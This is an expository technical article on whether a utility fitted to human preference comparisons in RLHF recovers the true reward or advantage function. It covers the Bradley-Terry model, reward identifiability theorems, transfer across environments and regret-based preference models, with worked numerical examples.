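# Can a utility fitted to preference comparisons stand in for the true reward or advantage function?

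## Fitting a utility to comparisons: the model and what it is taken to show

Preference learning trains AI systems from comparisons. People look at two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers from a chatbot or two clips of a simulated robot, and pick the one they like better. An algorithm learns from many such choices to give each piece of behaviour a single numerical score, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour with a high score. Developers of large language models call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the network that computes the score the reward model.

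In economics, a utility is a number that tracks what someone prefers. Work on RLHF often treats the fitted score as an estimate of a utility, or "true reward", that already lay behind people's choices. Whether that is right depends on how people made those choices, and a record of choices contains very little information about that.

### From one comparison to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. The question was whether the chatbot knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and recent sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

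Fitting a score uses only the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other answer $y_l$, not the annotator's reason for the choice. The annotator may have known that Ramaphosa was right, liked whole sentences, or found the caveat reassuring. The preference-generating process is everything that went into the choice, including what the annotator was judging, how attentively, and who the annotator was. A learning method replaces this process with a preference model, a formula for the probability that an annotator picks one option over another.

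The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a score $r(x,y)$, and only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give an even split, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large whenever the scores made the actual choice look unlikely:

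$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about the president and 80 of them pick GPT-4's. If $d$ is GPT-4's score minus the other answer's, the average loss is $-0.8\log\sigma(d)-0.2\log(1-\sigma(d))$. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-0.8$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(d)=0.8$, which gives $d=\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. The loss depends only on this gap, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 101.39 and 100.

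The formula also gives predictions for pairs that nobody compared. If 80% of annotators also preferred the "Jacob Zuma" answer to some third answer, the two gaps would add up to 2.77, and the model would predict that 94% prefer GPT-4's answer to the third one, though the actual share might be 80% or 99%.

In practice nobody collects 100 judgments per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. With that much data, it is easy to estimate a separate score for each contestant. Reward modelling typically has $N$ answers and $N/2$ comparisons, with each answer appearing once, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. So the reward model computes the score from features of the text.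 In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses internally to represent the prompt and answer (4,096 of them for a small LLaMA model), and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The score of an answer that nobody has judged then depends on how similar its features are to those of judged answers.

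### Where the formula comes from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Paired-comparison methods grew out of experimental design and psychometrics. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport among their main uses. The Elo rating in chess uses the same formula on a different scale.

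R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry model in 1959 from the principle that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. If that holds, and no option is ever ruled out, each option has a positive number, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to that number. With two options, and each number written as the exponential of a utility, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

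Sun and colleagues give a third derivation, which is closer to annotation. Each answer has a fixed utility. An annotator perceives each answer's utility plus a personal bias, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula; if it follows a normal distribution, the result is a slightly different model due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. They add that the Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived by putting all the randomness in the contest rather than in the scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects further motivations, including an argument that under plausible constraints it is the simplest model of its kind. Because so many different assumptions lead to the same formula, a good fit is little evidence of which ones are true of the annotators.

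In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. Annotators compared pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. A neural network scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. Most tasks needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. They wrote that the reward estimate can be read as a predictor of preferences if one views it as a hidden factor that explains the judgments. But the score looks like a reward in the technical sense, defined below, because it is summed over moments.

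### Reward and advantage in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor at position 1, 2 or 3, counted in steps from a door. Its position is the state. At each step it takes one of two actions, forward or back, but a wall at position 3 keeps it in place if it tries to go back. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the task ends at the door. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some point until the end, so walking straight to the door from position 3 has a return of −3. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. For now, $\gamma=1$.

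The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Under the best policy, which always moves forward, the values $V^*$ are −1, −2 and −3. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. The optimal advantage is $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, by the amount of return that action loses.

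| Position | Action | Reward | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | back | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | forward | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | back | −1 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | forward | −1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | back (wall) | −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

The advantage varies between rows, although the reward is the same in every row. The advantage also depends on things that don't affect the reward, such as the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, going back from position 2 loses 1.54 instead of 2.

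In one clip the robot walks from position 3 to position 1, and in another it walks from 1 to 3. The partial return (the sum of rewards within the clip) is −2 for both, so the formula of Christiano and colleagues predicts an even split. The advantages add up to 0 for the first clip and −4 for the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a similar example and suspect that most readers will prefer the clip with the good moves. They propose that preferences depend on regret, the negated sum of advantages. The same logistic formula, based on regret instead of partial return, gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. If people do judge clips this way, a network trained on their choices has learned something other than a reward.

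For a chatbot, the difference between reward and advantage mostly disappears. Many RLHF methods treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action that ends the task. Then $Q^*$ is the reward, and the advantage is the reward minus the best reward available for that prompt. The two differ by a constant within each prompt, so we can't tell them apart by comparing answers to the same prompt.

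### What training does with the score

Policy training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

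The exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point, is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A gap of 1.39 between two answers multiplies the odds between them by 4 when $\beta=1$, and by about a million when $\beta=0.1$. So the size of a gap has consequences for behaviour, and so does any error in it.

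### Four claims about a fitted score

People often conflate four claims about a fitted score, although the claims need quite different support: that the score predicts comparisons, that it ranks options correctly, that a true utility exists, and that the score equals that utility.

Prediction needs the least. It takes new comparisons from the same kind of annotators on the same kind of pairs, and a score whose probabilities match how often people choose each side. Anyone can check this on comparisons held back from training. Nothing in the check requires a utility behind the choices: a score that has picked up annotators' taste for caveats predicts well if annotators do have that taste. A score that passes is a preference-consistent utility, which is a statement about its agreement with data. (Some data admit no such score, for instance when preferences run in a circle.)

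Correct ranking is in one way a weaker requirement, since the probabilities can be wrong as long as the order is right. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency, meaning that the fitted and true scores agree on which of any two options is higher. They argue that a reward model needs nothing more. But the true order is hidden, so their claim depends on annotators picking the truly better option at least half the time, and more reliably as the true gap grows. Even annotators who meet this condition mislabel many pairs. For example, with standard logistic noise and normally distributed true utilities with a standard deviation of 1, they label about 67% of random pairs correctly, so a perfect ranker would disagree with about a third of the labels. If the condition fails, more data does not help. Had 80% of annotators preferred "Jacob Zuma" for its brevity, the fitted score would have predicted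 their preferences perfectly and ranked the wrong president higher.

The order of the rewards is enough for the uses Sun and colleagues have in mind, such as drawing several answers and keeping the best one, but not for every use. A KL-regularised policy also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. In tasks with several steps, a change that preserves the order of individual rewards can reverse the order of their sums. For example, a clip with rewards 2 and 2 has a higher total than one with rewards 0 and 3, but if all the rewards are squared, its total is lower, at 8 against 9.

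The claim that a true utility exists has its best-known support in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences over lotteries, gambles with known probabilities, and has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
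- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, does not change the preference.

A person satisfies all four exactly when there is some function $u$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The preferences fix $u$ except for its zero point and unit, so $u$ is cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of the gaps between its values are meaningful. For a finite list of sure options, completeness and transitivity are enough to give a numerical ranking, but it is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters.

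In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that the method relies on this theorem even though essentially none of its conditions hold for annotators. He says that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be intransitive when the options are complex, and reduce many dimensions to one number. These objections vary in strength. Intransitive choices violate an axiom, as do choices that change with the wording when the options are otherwise the same. Drifting preferences can still be represented by a utility at each moment, but a label collected once and reused for years may no longer match them. Having many dimensions violates no axiom if the person trades them off consistently.

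Even if the axioms hold, it remains an open question what the utility is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes taking utility as basic, with preferences following from it, from taking preferences as basic, with utility derived from them. On the first view, "a true utility exists" is a claim about the person's mind, which the theorem does not establish. On the second, it means only that the preferences are orderly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, discussing Leonard Savage's related theorem, records the objection that someone's preferences could satisfy the axioms and yet be quite disconnected from their actual desires, though it also says that inference to the best explanation favours the realistic reading. Machine learning papers mostly assume the first view. Rafailov and colleagues write that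 preferences "are assumed to be generated by some latent reward model". In experiments with simulated annotators, the assumption is true by construction. Christiano and colleagues, for example, had a program answer each query by looking up the game's real reward. Success in such experiments is evidence that the algorithm works when a reward exists, but not that people have one.

Claiming that the score *equals* the utility requires all of this and much more. The fit can at best recover the utility up to an added constant, and if annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural-network reward model converges to the true reward up to a constant as comparisons accumulate. Their proof assumes that the true reward is smooth, the features contain the information it depends on, training is near-optimal, and the noise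 has the Bradley-Terry form.

That last condition matters because the assumed noise determines how a preference rate converts into a utility gap. The 80% preference becomes a gap of 1.39 under logistic noise and 0.84 under standard normal noise. It becomes 1.61 under the assumption Christiano and colleagues made, that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. These assumptions change more than the units. A 99% preference becomes 4.60 under logistic noise and 2.33 under normal noise, so the ratio between the two gaps rises from about 1.6 to about 2. Under the 10% allowance, no gap, however large, yields a 99% preference. Estimates are also least reliable for lopsided pairs, where a small change in the preference rate changes the gap most. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logistic gap, while moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing options that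 are fairly close in reward.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the gap between two utilities reflects the gambles a person would accept, but in a Bradley-Terry fit it reflects how consistently annotators choose the same side, even if the difference is trivial. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, which produces a large gap. If annotators split 80 to 20 between an answer naming the right president and one naming the wrong president, because some of them do not know which is right, the gap is 1.39. The fitted score would then penalize the spelling mistake more than the factual error, and training a policy on it would reinforce that ordering, although hardly any of those annotators would accept a real risk of a wrong answer to avoid a typo.

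## Trajectory comparisons when the assumed noise model is correct

In the ideal case, an annotator adds up a true reward over each clip and then chooses between clips exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The learner can ask about every pair often enough to know the choice probabilities exactly. No real dataset comes close to this, but anything the learner cannot work out in this case also cannot be worked out from a finite sample of the same answers.

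Even this annotator's choices usually fit many different reward functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which ones, for comparisons and several other kinds of data.

### Rewards that fit equally well

A data source can be treated as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity. For noisy comparisons, $f(R)$ is the full list of choice probabilities. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. A learner that fits the data perfectly can therefore end up with any reward function that $f$ maps to the same data as the true one.

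Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let $g(R)$ be the thing someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if all rewards in a group lead to the same result:

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

For example, a chatbot's reward model can be off by an unknown constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the choice of the best answer to a prompt, but they can distort a search for the prompts on which the chatbot does worst.

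The theorems apply to tasks with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. A full trajectory begins in a starting state and never ends. A task that stops is treated as staying in a terminal state with zero reward. A fragment is any stretch of consecutive steps.

### Potential shaping

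Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. It changes a reward function without changing which policies are best. A potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number, which must be zero for terminal states, and the new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a trajectory through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the added terms sum to

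$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. On a full trajectory the last term vanishes, because $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero or because the trajectory has reached a terminal state. So the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever happens after the start. The returns of two full trajectories from the same starting state change by the same amount, so the difference between them, and hence the choice probability, stays the same.

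In the corridor from the previous section, let the potential be −1, −2 and −3 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and 0 at the door. (The discount factor there was 1, but the terms still cancel as long as the robot reaches the door.) The reward for a step forward changes from −1 to 0, the reward for going back from position 1 or 2 changes from −1 to −2, and the reward for bumping into the wall stays at −1. The new rewards equal the optimal advantages in the earlier table because the potential equals each state's optimal value.

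The annotator now compares two episodes that start at position 3. In one, the robot walks straight to the door, and in the other, it turns back once after its first step and needs five steps. The returns are −3 and −5 under the original reward, and 0 and −2 under the shaped one. The gap is 2 under both, so the annotator prefers the direct walk 88% of the time either way. Comparing full episodes from position 3 therefore cannot show whether the annotator was adding up rewards or advantages.

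Comparing episodes with different starting states can reveal the shaping. Under the original reward, a direct walk has a return of −1 from position 1 and −3 from position 3. Under the shaped reward both returns are 0, so the annotator would be indifferent. A lemma in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) shows that for any two distributions over trajectories whose starting states have different distributions, some potential reverses the preference between them. Comparisons of full trajectories therefore fail to detect only those potentials that have the same value $k$ at every starting state, which Skalse and colleagues call $k$-initial.

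Shaping does not change how policies rank by expected return. It changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, since a policy has no influence on where it starts. The argument in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this holds whatever the probabilities with which actions lead to next states.

### Redistribution over successor states

Suppose an action sends a robot left or right with equal chance. One reward function gives 0 for ending up on the left and 2 for the right. Another gives 10 for the left and −8 for the right. The mean reward is 1 under both. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward function that preserves the mean reward of every action in every state. Such a change can also assign any reward to impossible transitions, since they don't affect the mean.

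S′-redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return, so it is harmless as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

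Demonstrations don't reveal a redistribution of reward that preserves the mean, because the expert must choose the action before knowing which way the robot will go. An annotator who watches clips sees where the robot ended up, so the reward for each outcome affects their choice. With rewards of 0 on the left and 2 on the right, the annotator picks the clip that ends on the right 88% of the time, but with 10 on the left and −8 on the right, they almost never pick it.

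### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues prove separate theorems for noisy and noiseless comparisons, for fragments and full trajectories, and for lotteries. A noiseless annotator always picks the option with the higher return. The last column of the table is about a policy for the environment where the learner collected the data.

| Comparisons | What stays unknown | Enough to find the best policy? |
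|---|---|---|
| Noisy, fragments of any length (Theorem 3.8) | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy, full trajectories (3.9) | $k$-initial potential shaping; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless, fragments of any length (3.10) | Rewards of impossible transitions; the scale; in some environments everything about the other rewards except their order and which of them are zero | Not always |
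| Noiseless, full trajectories (3.11) | At least $k$-initial shaping, the scale and rewards of unreachable transitions | Not always |
| Lotteries over full trajectories (3.12) | $k$-initial shaping, the scale and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |

The proof for noisy fragments takes one line. The learner asks the annotator to compare a single step with a fragment of length zero, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. If the annotator prefers the step with probability $p$, then

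$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the annotator responds to differences in return. The theorem treats $\lambda$ as known. A learner who does not know it recovers only the product $\lambda R$, so the scale stays open.

This result depends on questions that few annotation projects ask, such as whether one step is better than none. When clips have equal length, adding a constant to every reward does not change the answers. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. Still, comparing fragments can distinguish rewards that comparing full trajectories cannot. For example, the two corridor clips from the previous section tie under the original reward but not under the shaped one.

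For full trajectories, the learner can pick one as a reference and compare all the others with it. This gives every return relative to the reference, but not the return of the reference itself. Two rewards therefore fit the same data when their returns differ by the same constant on every full trajectory. Such rewards can differ only by potential shaping, because any two continuations from a reachable state can follow the same opening. Under each reward, the opening contributes the same amount to both trajectories, so the two rewards must differ by the same amount on each continuation. That amount depends only on the state, and it is the potential.

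Even if an annotator stated the exact return of each full trajectory, this would only fix the constant $k$ at zero and leave the rest of the ambiguity in place.

If the annotator compares gambles over trajectories, such as a coin flip between two trajectories against a third for certain, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies with the return as the utility. The preferences then determine the returns up to a choice of zero point and unit. Skalse and colleagues show that changing these is the same as applying $k$-initial shaping and positive scaling to the reward.

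### Why noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones

A perfect annotator teaches the learner less than one who makes mistakes. In a one-step task, for example, a robot can accept a sure reward of 1 or gamble on an even chance of 0 or 3. The gamble is better because its mean reward is 1.5. If the top prize were 1.5 instead of 3, the gamble's mean would be 0.75, and the sure reward would be better.

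In both cases, a perfect annotator who compares outcomes ranks the top prize above 1, and 1 above 0. A logistic annotator prefers a prize of 3 to nothing 95% of the time, but a prize of 1.5 to nothing only 82% of the time. Mistakes become rarer as the gap between the outcomes grows, so their frequency measures the gap. The noisy answers therefore carry cardinal information, while the perfect ones carry only ordinal information.

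Perfect answers can sometimes make up for this when returns are sums over several steps. Skalse and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second action once. Any reward that fits the answers must reproduce this tie, so it must keep the ratio between the two rewards, and only the scale remains unknown. In another of their examples, the agent collects a positive reward on its first step and zero forever after, and any positive value for that first reward fits the perfect annotator's answers.

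How much a learner can infer from noise in preferences depends on the form of the noise. Suppose an annotator makes a mistake 10% of the time, however large the difference in value between the options. They will prefer each of two prizes to nothing 90% of the time, even if one prize is worth much more than the other, so the learner can infer which option is better in each comparison but not by how much. Other forms of noise can provide information about the size of the difference, but the learner must know the form to interpret it correctly.

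Suppose the noise is standard normal, but a learner with unlimited data assumes it is logistic. The robot can choose between a sure reward of 1.3 and an even chance of 2.33 or 0, which has a mean of about 1.16. The annotator prefers 1.3 to 0 90.3% of the time and 2.33 to 0 99% of the time. The learner converts these rates into rewards of 2.23 and 4.60. It then values the gamble at 2.30, just above the 2.23 it assigns to the sure reward, so it picks the wrong action even though it ranks every outcome correctly.

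### Using the reward in a different environment

Developers often train a robot in simulation and then run it in the real world, where actions lead to next states with slightly different probabilities. The earlier example had an action that sends a robot left or right, and two rewards, (0, 2) and (10, −8), with the left outcome first. If the robot can also choose an option worth 3 for certain, that option is better under both rewards at even odds, since the action is worth 1. If the odds of left and right change to 90/10, the action's mean is $0.9\times 0+0.1\times 2=0.2$ under the first reward and $0.9\times 10+0.1\times(-8)=8.2$ under the second. A policy trained on the second reward would then take the action, although it is worth only 0.2 if the first reward is the true one.

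The theorem on transfer (Theorem 4.2) shows that the error can be arbitrarily large. If the mean is 1 at even odds and the reward on the left is $x$, the reward on the right must be $2-x$. The mean at 90/10 is then $0.8x+0.2$, which can take any value because $x$ can. Similarly, for any action whose odds differ between the two environments, and any mean we choose, some reward agrees with the data from the first environment and gives the action that mean in the second.

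A smaller change in the odds helps only if the rewards are bounded. At 51/49 the mean is $0.02x+0.98$, so a mean of 8.2 requires rewards of 361 and −359. If the rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the mean stays between 0.82 and 1.18.

Skalse and Abate extend the theorem by measuring how differently two rewards rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that after any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, every group contains rewards that are as far apart as the scale allows. Their example is a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right lands the agent to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three squares then has the same mean as a reward of −1 for the middle square and 2 for each of the others. On a dry floor the agent always lands on the middle square, so going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under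 the second. These are worst cases. A learner that prefers simple rewards would probably choose the uniform 1, and would be right if the true reward is also simple.

The theorem covers every data source that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. These sources are the Q-function and anything computable from it, including the optimal advantage, the optimal policies, and demonstrations by experts who are perfect or whose noise follows the usual models. The theorem does not cover noisy comparisons of trajectories by an annotator who adds up rewards. Such comparisons directly distinguish (0, 2) from (10, −8), so a learner can use them to work out the correct 0.2 at the new odds. But if annotators judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, their choices depend only on optimal advantages, and the theorem covers comparisons too.

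Making the reward a function of only the state and action would rule out S′-redistribution mathematically, but the problem would remain if the true reward depends on where the robot ends up. The learner would assign the action a reward of 1 and keep using that value at 90/10, where the action is worth 0.2.

Comparisons of full trajectories have two transfer problems. First, they do not constrain the reward for transitions that the first environment never allowed, so if the action can also send the robot through a trapdoor in the second environment, the reward for that outcome could be anything. The second problem arises when the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate use a task in which the agent goes from a start to a goal, either directly or through a middle state. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 0.5, and the detour gives 0 on its first step and 1 on its second. With $\gamma=0.9$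 the detour has a return of 0.9. Potential shaping can change its two rewards to −9 and 11, but the return is still $-9+0.9\times 11=0.9$, so comparisons of full trajectories cannot detect the change. With $\gamma=0.8$ the original detour has a return of 0.8 and the shaped one −0.2, so the shaped reward favours the direct route.

Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the learner knows that the left-or-right action has a mean of 1 at even odds and 0.2 at 90/10, it can solve two equations for the two unknowns and get (0, 2). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses the dynamics under which an expert should demonstrate next. After a warm-up that uses each of the available dynamics in turn, it picks those it expects to learn most from. It needs substantially fewer demonstrations than a learner that does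 not choose. The resulting reward transfers to all the available environments, but in other environments, the parts of the reward that no demonstration covered still cause error. The method's guarantees hold for small tasks in which the reward is a weighted sum of features.

### More than one objective

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the annotator follows a known formula, but gives the annotator several utilities, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car, instead of the single reward considered so far. The annotator can prefer one of two trajectories, or call them equal or incomparable.

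Suppose one ride is 3 points better on speed and 3 points worse on safety than another. The differences sum to zero, so a Bradley-Terry model based on the sum predicts an even split, just as it does for two identical rides. In Drago and colleagues' model, the chance of a preference depends on the sum of the differences, and the chance of "incomparable" rises with their spread. The annotator will therefore tend to call the first two rides incomparable and the identical rides equal.

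With unlimited answers, what the learner can determine then depends on the number of objectives. This result assumes that each utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. The learner can always identify the sum of the utilities. With two objectives, it cannot tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, it cannot recover the individual objectives at all, because infinitely many mixtures of them have the same sum and spread. For example, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) both sum to zero and have the same spread up to rounding, so they produce the same answers.

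A policy that is best for the equally weighted average of the learned objectives is also best for the equally weighted average of the true ones. With two objectives, a policy that is best under some other weighting of the learned objectives is also best under some weighting of the true ones, though not necessarily the same one, provided the learner does not set the annotator's sensitivity to conflict too low. With three objectives, this is only approximately true for weightings far from equal.

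### When the annotator departs from the model

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their theorems is that they require the data to come from the process the learner assumes. They consider it unlikely that this ever holds perfectly. Human demonstrations, for example, are rarely optimal and rarely follow the standard noise model.

Skalse and Abate worked out how much misspecification the standard models of demonstrations tolerate. A common model has the expert choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their advantage. To rank all policies correctly, a learner using this model can be wrong only about how sharply the expert responds to advantages. If the learner only needs to find the best policy in the same environment, it can tolerate any expert that tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. A learner that assumes a perfect expert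 tolerates no misspecification for either goal.

In the comparison examples above, a wrong value of $\lambda$ multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while normal noise in place of logistic noise changes the best action. Both errors concern the noise, but an annotator whose noise is exactly logistic can still be judging something other than the sum of rewards.

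## A delivery game: do people compare rewards or the quality of decisions?

When people choose between two clips, they may be adding up the rewards in each clip or judging how good the decisions were. Knox and colleagues tested both ideas, keeping the logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry model and changing only the quantity that goes into it. They first worked out what a learner could infer from unlimited answers of each kind, then collected answers from people who had learned to play a delivery game.

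### Partial return and regret

For two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the partial return model is

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in\tau_1} r_t-\sum_{t\in\tau_2} r_t\Big),$$

and the regret model is

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2)-\text{regret}(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_{t\in\tau}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

If every action has a certain outcome, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward plus the value of the next state. The values of the states in between then cancel, which leaves

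$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t\in\tau} r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

Regret is the best total available at the start of the clip minus the best total still possible after it, including the reward from the clip itself. For example, when the corridor robot walks from position 1 to position 3, its regret is $-1-(-2-3)=4$.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash looks likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. Suppose also that the crash has become unavoidable by the end of the first clip, and that a scrape was the best possible outcome in the second. The partial returns are 0 for the first clip and −5 for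 the second, so an annotator who adds up rewards prefers the first 99% of the time. But the first clip's regret is $0-(0-100)=100$ and the second's is $-5-(-5+0)=0$, so an annotator who judges regret almost always prefers the second.

The models also treat luck differently. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100. An annotator who adds up rewards prefers a clip of someone winning to a clip of someone who never bought a ticket. Under the regret model, buying the ticket has a regret of 0.9 whether it wins or not.

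### Recovering the best policies

Suppose an annotator who follows one of these models compares every pair of clips of some fixed length infinitely often. The learner then picks any reward function and discount factor that fit the answers as well as possible. Knox and colleagues call the preference model identifiable if the learner's choice always has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward and discount factor. This requirement is weaker than recovering the true reward. In the corridor, a learner that found the optimal advantages instead of the true reward of −1 per step would meet it, because both make walking to the door optimal.

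The regret model is identifiable. A learner that fits the answers perfectly ranks all clips by regret in the same order as the annotator. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal. The zero-regret clips therefore contain all the optimal actions in every state and no others, and any policy that takes only those actions is optimal. The proof only requires the annotator to pick the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties, so it covers both perfect and noisy annotators.

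However, the theorem assumes that the annotator ranks clips by regret, which requires knowing which actions are best. The learner can find the optimal policy because the annotator's answers already contain it. Adding up rewards requires less knowledge, since the annotator only has to evaluate what happened in the clip.

### Three failures of partial return

**Noiseless labels.** As the gamble in the previous section showed, a perfect annotator who adds up rewards reveals only the order of the outcomes. In Knox and colleagues' version, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble on an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11 but play safe if it is 9. This annotator gives the same answers in both cases, ranking winning first, playing safe second and losing last. A perfect annotator who judges regret ranks winning and losing equally, above playing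 safe, when the prize is 11, but ranks playing safe above both when it is 9.

Knox and colleagues show that the same failure can occur without any randomness. Suppose an agent can end a task directly for a reward of −2, or take a two-step route. If each step of the route gives −0.5, the route is better, with a total of −1. If each step gives −1.5, the total is −3 and ending directly is better. In both cases, a perfect annotator who compares single steps prefers either step of the route to ending directly. Longer clips would distinguish these two cases, but Knox and colleagues construct a similar example for any fixed clip length.

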